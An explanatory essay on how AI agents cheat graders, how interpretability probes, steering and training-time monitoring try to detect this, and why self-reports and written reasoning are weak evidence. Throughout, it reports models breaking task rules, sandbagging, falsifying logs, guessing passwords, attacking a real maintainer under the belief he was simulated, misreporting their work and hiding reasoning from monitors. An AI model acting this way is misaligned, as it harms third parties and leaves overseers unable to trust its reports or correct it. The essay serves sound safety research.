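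Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks without being told to. The institute counted any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule as cheating. It treats its results as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may have missed some cases. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all of the cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced concern about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

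In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

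Gray Swan also counts behavior other than attempts to fool a scorer. Faisal describes an example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. An agent might do that because it cares only about freeing space, or because it didn't check who needed the file.

An average cheating rate can also hide a weakness. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, which never copied an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments. An agent can therefore reliably avoid one kind of cheating and still cheat in other ways.

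### Whether falling rates mean better conduct

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan's for GPT-6.2 Astra are only about five months apart, but they come from different tasks, so they don't measure a decline. Within Gray Swan's test, however, Gemini 4 Neon did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the seven lowest scores all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't simply have trained their models on the answers.

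Real improvement is plausible because, after the July breach, OpenAI expanded its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. A paperclip-making agent that ran out of wire, for example, could earn reward by reporting the shortage and would have less reason to seek reward elsewhere.

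METR warned in June that it could become more worried if visible misbehaviour fell sharply, because models might have learned to evade detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse ones. METR had specific grounds for concern. In incidents that OpenAI reported to it, the model had tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR also saw the model reason extensively about the evaluation. Without such evidence, the same argument could be used against any model, because it treats visible cheating as reassuring and its absence as worrying.

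Models could also have learned to avoid only the kinds of cheating that developers check for, without learning to hide anything. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, first with the standard instructions and then with two increasingly strict warnings against cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the stricter warning, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more after a warning. The warnings reduced cheating but didn't give the models a general aversion to it.

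In Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, some models almost never cheated on standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is achievable. Another possible explanation is that harder tasks contain more loopholes, but fixing the loopholes can't settle which explanation is right, because a model with no way to cheat will look honest even if it would cheat given the chance.

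The tests by Kouremetis and Thaman predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't show that its low score is misleading. Researchers could check whether it is by giving the model tasks with no honest solution and a shortcut unlike anything in its training. They could also repeat Højmark and colleagues' swapped-belief experiment on it. If it stayed honest even when it believed that the grader rewarded cheating and its developers wanted honesty, its good conduct would depend less on what it expects graders to check. Even then, it might have stayed honest because it recognized the test. METR says that outside evaluators can't use ordinary pre-release testing to rule out that models are just getting better at evading monitors, because this requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

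## What interpretability methods can detect and rule out

Behavioural tests struggle to distinguish an agent that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to recognize when someone is checking. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, offers another kind of evidence. Developers who could look inside the paperclip maker might search for a concealed goal of making ducks, a representation of the grader that guides the agent's behaviour, or a disposition to switch if the agent came across something more rewarding than paperclips.

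Current methods have some chance of finding a concealed goal or a representation of the grader, because both can affect what the network computes during ordinary work. Brittle alignment may be harder to detect because it is a disposition, which might have no detectable effect until something triggers it.

### A disposition without a present goal

Researchers who looked inside a reward planner might find it predicting the reward for its paperclip plans, and infer that it would make ducks instead if it predicted more reward for them. They would find no goal of making ducks, because the agent doesn't have one yet. An agent that acts from habit wouldn't predict reward for its plans, so researchers wouldn't have even that evidence.

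Suppose developers install identical copies of a habit agent in two factories and keep training both. Each copy initially makes ducks one hour in a million. Both graders give 1.0 for an hour of paperclips, but the first gives 1.3 for an hour of ducks and the second gives 0.7. By the earlier equation, the first copy makes ducks half the time after about 3.3 million updates, while the second makes them more and more rarely. Because the copies had the same weights when they were installed, inspecting the weights then could not have shown which one would shift. To predict the shift, the developers would also have to examine the grader, the tasks and the learning algorithm.

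If the developers stop training the agent, its weights determine how it would respond to reading in a manual that ducks earn more. But predicting that response from the weights alone would require understanding the whole network thoroughly. Most interpretability methods instead examine activations, the numbers a network produces as it processes a particular input. If nothing in the input concerns ducks, the activations may contain nothing about them.

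### How probes and steering work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe treats a concept as a direction in the space of these lists. To find it, researchers give the model two prompts that differ only in the concept and subtract one set of activations from the other. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. It compared a prompt saying that the assistant is writing code with prompts adding that it is in training and that someone will grade its work.

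In a network with only two activations, the plain prompt might produce (1, 1) and the prompt about grading (3, 1), so the direction for "grading" would be the difference, (2, 0). The researchers then take the activations from some other text, subtract the average, and measure the cosine of the angle between the result and this direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A result of (4, 3) scores 4/5 = 0.8, and a result of (0, 5) scores 0.

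A high score means that the activations resemble those produced by the prompts about grading. This could happen for a trivial reason, such as both texts discussing correctness. Even if the network represents a grader, it may not use that representation to choose its actions.

Steering tests whether a model's representation of grading influences its behaviour. While the model is running, researchers add or subtract a multiple of the direction that represents grading in its activations, and observe what changes. Because any interference can disrupt a model, they also steer with an irrelevant direction, such as the difference between its activations for "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". If subtracting the grading direction changes the behaviour much more than subtracting the irrelevant one, the representation of grading probably influences the behaviour.

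Probes and steering both require researchers to choose a concept in advance, so they test only for concepts someone has already thought of. A newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, translates the activations at a token into a short text description, which could in principle include something nobody had asked about. The descriptions can also contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats them as a sign that the model associates its situation with a concept, not as proof that the model is reasoning about it.

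### Unspoken signs of the grader

Anthropic used this tool to look for grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8, meaning signs that the model was representing a grader or scoring rules. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each episode into descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

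In about 5% of the episodes, the activations showed reasoning about grading, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it and the model never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. This figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading.

Both figures are uncertain. If a model represents its grader at only one token in a thousand, a random sample of 50 tokens will include such a token in about 5% of episodes, so the method would miss most of them. False positives matter just as much. If one flagged description is enough to count an episode, and the judge wrongly flags one in a thousand, about 5% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will be counted as grader-aware even if none are. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness wasn't simply an artifact of the tool, but it doesn't trust the method to give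 precise rates.

The judge also comes from the same model family as the model it was judging. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that most of the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment come from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human judges or models from another developer could check a sample of the same descriptions.

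The evidence from Claude Mythos 5 is stronger because Anthropic compared different kinds of task and used two methods. It sorted its programming environments by how likely they seemed to let a model exploit an AI grader. Grader awareness was more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Linear probe scores were also higher in the high-risk environments and, within them, on the episodes that the language tool had flagged. A summary by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026) gives rates in high-risk environments of about 24% for any grader awareness and 6% for exploitative awareness.

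Anthropic sorted the environments based on their prompts and objectives, so the result doesn't show that the model itself tracks which tasks are easier to hack. Grader awareness may be more common in high-risk environments simply because their prompts look more like tests.

In these environments, both harmless and exploitative awareness grew over training, though harmless awareness grew more. This resembles the growing influence of the grader that Højmark and colleagues found by changing o3's beliefs, but a model can represent its grader more often without giving the grader's preferences more weight. Anthropic made the awareness measurements on a version of Mythos 5 that differed in important ways from the final one.

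Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features that researchers can label. It found no suitable features, and suspects that either the features didn't exist or its way of interpreting them was inadequate. A failure to find a representation is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. If Anthropic had used only this method, it might have concluded that Mythos 5 had no grader awareness.

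One episode from training resembles the discovery of the ducks. A coding agent was working in a repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and the task didn't forbid looking at it. The agent used the solution, justified its choices as ordinary engineering, and didn't mention the source in its final report. When the agent justified a choice, the language tool's output described reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than an attempt to match the grader. The researchers had probes for reward hacking, but a probe for boredom flagged the episode first, so they caught it partly by luck.

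### Suppressing the representation of the grader

To test whether grader awareness affected what Mythos 5 did, Anthropic subtracted three grader-related directions while the model worked in the high-risk environments. It kept the steering weak enough that the quality of the output hardly suffered. The researchers counted three habits they suspected the graders of encouraging:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls;
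- advertising the model's own good conduct;
- declaring that it was following the user's instructions.

All three habits became less common, and the model's reward for behaviour fell. It fell most when the researchers subtracted the direction for using a style that exploits an AI judge, the most specific of the three directions. This is good evidence that the representation of the grader helped produce the habits, and that the habits earned reward.

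The changes mostly affected presentation. The model solved the programming tasks in much the same way, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. A paperclip maker that responded like this would stop polishing the clips on top of each crate but keep making paperclips. That is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the paperclip making doesn't depend on the representation, though weak steering may leave enough of the representation intact to support it.

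The experiment also weakens the agent's representation of reward, whereas a discovery would give the agent a new source of reward. A weakened reward planner might keep making paperclips because it no longer has a reason to do anything else. To predict its response to the ducks, researchers would have to leave the representation intact and change what the agent believes the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. Another useful test, which Anthropic suggests, is to steer towards grader awareness and see whether hacking increases.

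Grader awareness was low in records of Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 for programming. Some of the habits that a grader encourages in training could therefore fade after release, which would be a small context-dependent shift. But grader awareness doesn't fully explain these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward decreased, while grader awareness fell only modestly. Developers who monitored only the model's representation of the grader would have missed whatever else was responsible.

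Steering experiments also hint that a model's good conduct can depend on its suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic subtracted three directions related to evaluation from Opus 4.8 in 200 simulated scenarios, deception, important omissions and cooperation with misuse all increased. In the scenarios that changed most, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning, but left it out of its answer or went ahead regardless.

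However, this steering was strong enough to make the output noticeably worse, and steering with irrelevant directions also increased misbehaviour, though by less. Some of the omissions could be poor work by a disrupted model. Anthropic tentatively concludes that awareness of evaluation may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. It describes the effects of similar interference on Mythos 5 as generally limited.

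In other cases, a model represents a grader while behaving well, and nobody knows whether the representation contributes to the behavior. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Anthropic reports that it declined to make major decisions for the user and kept pointing them to other people and a therapist. The language tool described its activations as "a reward-model scoring example", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model might have behaved just as well if it had represented the conversation as real, or its good behavior might have depended on the score it expected. Repeating the conversation with the representation suppressed would help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the researchers also repeated it with an irrelevant direction suppressed for comparison.

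### Why a planted objective is easier to find

Researchers can test whether their methods find hidden goals by training a model organism with a secret objective and asking colleagues who don't know the objective to uncover it. Success would show that the methods can detect at least some goals that a model doesn't reveal, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can detect brittle alignment.

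A planted objective already exists at the time of the search. Planting it usually takes many training examples, which may leave strong traces across many inputs. The searchers also know that there is something to find, and someone can tell them whether they are right. With an honest paperclip maker, they would be looking for its response to an object that appears nowhere in its work. If they found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the agent was robust or their methods had failed.

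Khalifa and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one with a few examples of cheating and one without, which would make a harder and more relevant test. Interpretability researchers could examine both versions before reinforcement learning, when neither cheated much, and predict which would learn to cheat. They would not be told which version had been trained on the examples. They would need many such pairs, because a correct prediction on one could be a lucky guess. With ten pairs, someone guessing at random would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

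Even this is easier than finding the disposition to switch to ducks, because the model had already seen examples of how to cheat. A harder test would use models that never saw the alternative in training and differed only in how they responded when they first read about it. Researchers would have to record those responses using saved copies of the models, then ask the searchers to predict them without showing the models anything about the alternative.

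### Detecting a shift from the weight updates

Instead of examining a finished model, developers can watch how training changes its weights. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for signs of reward hacking in the direction of this change. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W₀ is one of these matrices at the start and Wₜ is the same matrix after t updates, the total change is

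ΔWₜ = Wₜ − W₀

A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into a sum of simple parts:

ΔWₜ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs that resemble the pattern v and pushes the layer's output in the direction u, with strength σ. The parts come in order of strength, so u₁ is the main direction in which training changed the output.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. They compared a clean run with one in which the model learned to exploit a loophole, measuring in each the cosine between the direction u₁ at update 20 and at update 80. The cosine averaged about 0.8 (37 degrees) in the clean run and was about 0.6 (53 degrees) in the hacking run. In some layers of the hacking run it fell below 0.1, so the two directions were almost at right angles.

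This method is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to know what the loophole is. The paperclip maker's developers might notice that training was pushing the weights in a new direction before they knew that the direction represented ducks.

The experiment doesn't show that developers would notice the shift in time. In ordinary training, the flawed reward had risen to about 0.9 within about 50 updates, so the model was already hacking most of the time by update 80, and the comparison detected a shift that had already happened. Researchers would have to compare the model at much shorter intervals, such as every five updates, and record how often it hacked at each point to find out whether the direction turns before the behaviour changes. They would also have to show that the signal doesn't appear when a model learns a legitimate new skill, because a developer who trains on thousands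 of different tasks might see the direction turn repeatedly for harmless reasons.

Deng and colleagues also used the idea to slow hacking. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded the main directions of change. During reinforcement learning, they allowed changes to the output only along those directions. After two passes through the training problems, the true reward, measured without the loophole, had fallen to zero under ordinary training but stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 with the restriction. The restricted models also reached slightly higher peaks than the ordinary one, so the method hadn't just stopped them from learning.

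The delay in hacking depended on how many directions the researchers allowed. With one direction, the model didn't reach heavy hacking within 400 updates, while with five or ten it did so after about 200. More directions also give the model more freedom to learn useful things, so developers would have to weigh that freedom against protection. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary, and it covers one small model and one loophole.

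### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose that developers test the paperclip maker 300 times and it never shifts. If the true chance of a shift in each test is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no shift is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

An agent that shifts 1% of the time would pass 300 independent tests with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. At 95% confidence, 300 clean tests therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. More generally, n clean tests leave an upper limit of roughly 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests.

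A low upper limit on how often an agent shifts may still allow many shifts. If the agent shifts in 1% of relevant situations and meets 10,000 of them after release, developers should expect about 100 shifts. Even one would be serious if the agent could then secure the new reward permanently.

The limit also depends on how independent the tests are and how many shifts the probe detects. If the 300 tests are variations on ten scenarios, and the agent behaves the same way in every variation of each one, the developers have only ten independent results and the upper limit rises to about 26%. If the probe detects only half of all shifts, 300 clean readings leave a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. If nobody knows what share of shifts the probe misses, its clean readings set no limit.

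No number of tests helps with situations that the tests leave out. Let ε be the share of real situations that are unlike any in the tests. The overall rate of shifting is

(1 − ε) × (rate in familiar situations) + ε × (rate in unfamiliar ones)

Suppose testing shows that the failure rate in familiar situations is at most 0.1%, but 2% of real situations are unfamiliar. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 2.1%, almost all of it from situations that nobody tested. Ten times as many tests of the old kind would reduce this only to about 2.0%. If nobody has thought to include ducks in the paperclip maker's tests, we can't tell from the results how it would respond to them.

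Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions based on some 2,100 scenarios. If every scenario had offered the same kind of temptation and the model had never given in, the upper limit on how often it gives in would be about 0.14%. But the scenarios cover many subjects, and far fewer of them test for any one kind of shift. Anthropic says the audit may have blind spots, including thin coverage of very long tasks, groups of agents and impossible tasks, all of which have featured in experiments or incidents described above. It also says that no feasible number of sessions could characterize some very rare behaviours well, which it considers an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

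Interpretability could in principle avoid this limit, because an explanation of how a network works can cover inputs that nobody has tried. If researchers could prove that predicted reward never affects how the paperclip maker chooses its plans, they could rule out a switch caused by news about ducks without testing for it. Such a proof would require a nearly complete account of how the network makes decisions. The methods described here sample activations on particular inputs, so they face the same statistical limits as behavioural tests.

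### Inspecting the agent throughout training

Developers have more reason for optimism if they inspect the agent repeatedly instead of once. A monitor run on every training attempt receives every duck the grader receives, including the first. If ducks start out rare and spread as slowly as in the two-action model, developers would have plenty of time after the first duck to correct the grader, provided the monitor flagged that duck as a problem.

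Anthropic ran probes on every training transcript of Mythos 5 during most of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. Claude models grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this process revealed, but never used the probe scores directly as a reward. Doing so would have favoured any change that lowered the scores, including changes that only hid the behaviour from the probes.

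For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled episodes at every training step and checked whether the model had obtained answers from outside the task and been rewarded for it. In a large set of programming environments, this happened in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The rate stayed roughly stable throughout training. If this kind of rewarded cheating had spread as it did in the experiments described earlier, the measured rate should have risen.

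Monitoring also revealed an unintended source of reward. Some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and models that guessed common passwords or created new access keys could get further and earn reward. Anthropic noticed this relatively early in the run through manual review. Its checks before training had missed this, partly because it ran them with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. A wider review found that around half of the environments for this kind of computer work either encouraged hacking or allowed it.

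This is the most useful real example of repeated inspection, although the discovery came from reading transcripts, not from looking inside the network. It also shows that detecting a behavior can fail to prevent it. Anthropic removed the affected environments from future training runs, but the finished Mythos 5.1 still guessed passwords in every trial of a new test with similar login screens. Earlier Claude models did the same, so the tendency didn't come only from this run. In about 20% of the trials, Mythos 5.1 also tampered with the system in more serious ways.

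Monitoring also requires a way to distinguish problems from acceptable behaviour. Anthropic's automatic classifiers often could not clearly classify an action in these complex tasks as a hack or a legitimate solution. If a paperclip maker produced a duck, the problem would be obvious, but a slightly thinner paperclip that passed the same inspection might not be. And if rewarding an acceptable-looking action also changes how the agent behaves elsewhere, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, the training transcripts may contain no example of the new behaviour. Developers can reduce this risk by regularly testing saved versions of the agent on other tasks.

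Inspection during training can't cover what the agent reads after release, but developers can keep running the same probes. Anthropic found a low level of grader awareness in ordinary use of Mythos 5, so a sudden rise during an agent's work could mean that it has come across information about how someone will score it. Developers could then pause the agent and look at what it had found before it acted. This would work only if the agent's response involved a representation of the grader strong enough for the probe to detect. An agent that drifted by copying its own earlier actions might never produce one.

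## What an agent's own reports can reveal

If developers can't read the paperclip maker's disposition from its activations, they could simply ask about it. A language model can report on itself in at least four ways:

- It can state its values, such as wanting to make good paperclips.
- It can write out its reasoning while it works, for example that the counter won't notice thinner wire.
- It can admit afterwards that it ran one clip past the counter twice.
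- It can predict its own conduct, for instance that it would never make ducks, whatever they earned.

Only the agent's prediction of its own behavior bears directly on brittle alignment, and that prediction can be wrong even if it is sincere. Before the agent learns about ducks, its reasoning contains no plan to make them, and it has nothing to admit.

The identical habit agents work in two factories whose graders value ducks differently. If the developers ask each agent whether it will still be making paperclips after ten million more updates, both will give the same answer, so a confident yes or no will be wrong in one factory. Neither agent would be lying, but an agent can't discover an error in its grader by examining itself.

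An agent with fixed weights could also be wrong about itself, because the computation that answers questions about its behaviour may not be the one that chooses its actions. A reward planner that has only ever earned reward from paperclips might describe itself as devoted to paperclips. That description fits its record, and its developers probably describe it the same way, but it would still switch to ducks if it learned that they earn more reward.

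Another problem with statements of value is that developers train models to make them. Højmark and colleagues' user-pleasing model, for example, usually named users as its authority but slightly favoured the grader on most sets of tasks.

### How far written reasoning tracks action

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal a motive that the action alone would not. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late snapshot of o3 was asked for an odd number, but accompanying data described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model wrote that it would disregard the request and satisfy the grader. In another example, a model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such reasoning is.

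In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Even if every mention of a grader accompanied such an action, a monitor that searched for these mentions would miss at least a sixth of the actions. It could miss many more, because a model can mention a grader and then ignore it.

In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a broader kind of reasoning in the same o3 training run. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. They use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of its task's story, whether or not the model's beliefs are correct. A paperclip maker would be metagaming if it wondered whether someone would later inspect the crates, when its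 instructions never mentioned an inspection.

Over part of the run, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never said this in capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also became more common on a task where reasoning length barely changed.

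The model's incentives mattered more. In one task, the researchers told it that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. It mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. When the researchers instead told it that a score below the threshold would block deployment, they saw no such increase.

In a task where the model could give a safety board a falsified copy of its survey answers, Schoen and Nitishinskaya still could not tell from its reasoning why it took misaligned actions. It considered more and more possibilities about what would earn reward, while its rate of misaligned actions ended up about where it began. The model also increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" to refer to oversight outside the task. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot this, and a monitor that looked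 only for the word "grader" would have missed much of it.

After the run, OpenAI gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The effect on metagaming varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
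| Underperforming to avoid a restriction | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On the log task, where the result looks like a success, the model may have learned either to act well for good reasons or to stop writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these two possibilities apart. If the paperclip maker stopped mentioning inspections, its developers would face the same uncertainty.

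Written metagaming seems rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled assistant turns in ChatGPT traffic. These figures exclude anything a model represents without writing down, such as the unspoken grader awareness that Anthropic found in activations.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without writing out the steps. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do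 so over tens of thousands of words. Comparing 1.3 with 1.0 is far easier than solving a competition problem, so a paperclip maker could switch to ducks without writing down why. OpenAI's model card, quoted by The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's reasoning.

### Models that act against their own judgement

A model may use its reasoning to excuse an action, even when it writes at length. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test, and in its reasoning it called them simulated. It submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

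Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much that belief mattered. They cut off the record of the incident just before the model submitted the code and replaced it with a summary, as agents normally do with their own records on long tasks. They then edited the summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the real internet. Starting from each edited summary, they either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

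With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

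The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models. They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Inertia could also explain some of the attacks, since the models were resuming one already under way. Menon and colleagues' trading agents showed a similar inertia when they kept shares they knew they should sell. Researchers could test this by starting the models from a summary in which nobody had yet planned an attack.

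The models' reasoning would often have given a monitor little warning. Depending on the model, they considered possible harm to real people or systems in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. A paperclip maker might similarly persuade itself that the developers had meant to include ducks, and a monitor that trusted its reasoning would conclude that it was trying to obey.

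The models in this experiment judged an action without being asked to predict whether they would take it. An agent that knows an attack is wrong would probably predict that it wouldn't attack. If so, most of these models would have predicted their own conduct badly.

### Training a model to confess

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., OpenAI, December 2025) describes a way to get more honest reports from a model after it has answered. The model answers as usual, then writes a confession, a separate account of whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

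The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke faults such as false claims, scheming and reward hacking. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth. Training made confessions only modestly more honest, and many of the missed violations seem to be ones the model didn't recognize as violations.

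This is a serious gap for agents like Mythos 5. An agent that has convinced itself that its target is simulated could sincerely report that it did nothing wrong. The method also rewards the confession itself, so a reward-seeker would have reason to confess only while it expected the confession's grader to know the truth. And the paperclip maker could confess to making ducks only after it had made some. That would still help developers who inspect every training attempt, because a confession could flag the first duck as a problem.

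Without such training, a model's account of its own work can be false in ways that are easy to miss. In a quick and tentative test, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat on almost none of its tasks. Some cases that the automatic graders flagged looked at first like the graders' mistakes. On closer inspection, the model's reports gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did, so anyone who read only the reports would have thought the graders were wrong.

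### Whether models can observe and predict themselves

A report can also fail because the model has no access to what it is reporting. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the activations that represent a concept and added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might plant a thought in this way and asked whether it detected one. Because the planted concept appeared nowhere in the text, the model couldn't have answered correctly by rereading the conversation.

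Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, detected and named the planted concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It almost never claimed to notice something when Lindsey had planted nothing. The model missed the concept if the signal was too weak. When the signal was too strong, it became confused or talked about the concept without recognizing it as foreign.

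In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its reports about its intentions therefore depended partly on its internal states, but a planted state could produce a false report. Even perfect introspection of this kind would be little help against brittle alignment, because an agent that hasn't yet discovered an alternative reward source would have no thoughts about it to report.

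In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues finetuned models to predict simple properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the same records of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had access to information about itself that wasn't in the records. But the method failed on more complex tasks and on tasks too unlike those in training, and predicting how an agent would respond to its first encounter with an alternative reward source would be both.

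A fair test of self-prediction on long tasks would also have to account for rare events. If an agent gives in to 10 temptations out of 100, it can predict that it will never give in and be right 90% of the time, while missing all 10 cases in which it does. Researchers should count how many of the shifts the agent predicted, and compare its predictions with those of another model that had seen only the agent's record.

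### Reports from a model that suspects a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may report what it thinks the testers want to hear. Such suspicion is now very common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several of the properties that let overseers catch an agent are weakening. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in the institute's testing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

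The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real work. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models also call real deployments simulations. If a model suspected a test in 96% of tests and in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would be almost useless for telling the two apart. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to this, in which a judge uses readings of the model's activations to decide whether the model treated a situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

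peralice added one line to a task on which Fable 5.2 tended to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, but a fall that large means that Fable 5.2's good conduct partly depended on who it thought was measuring it.

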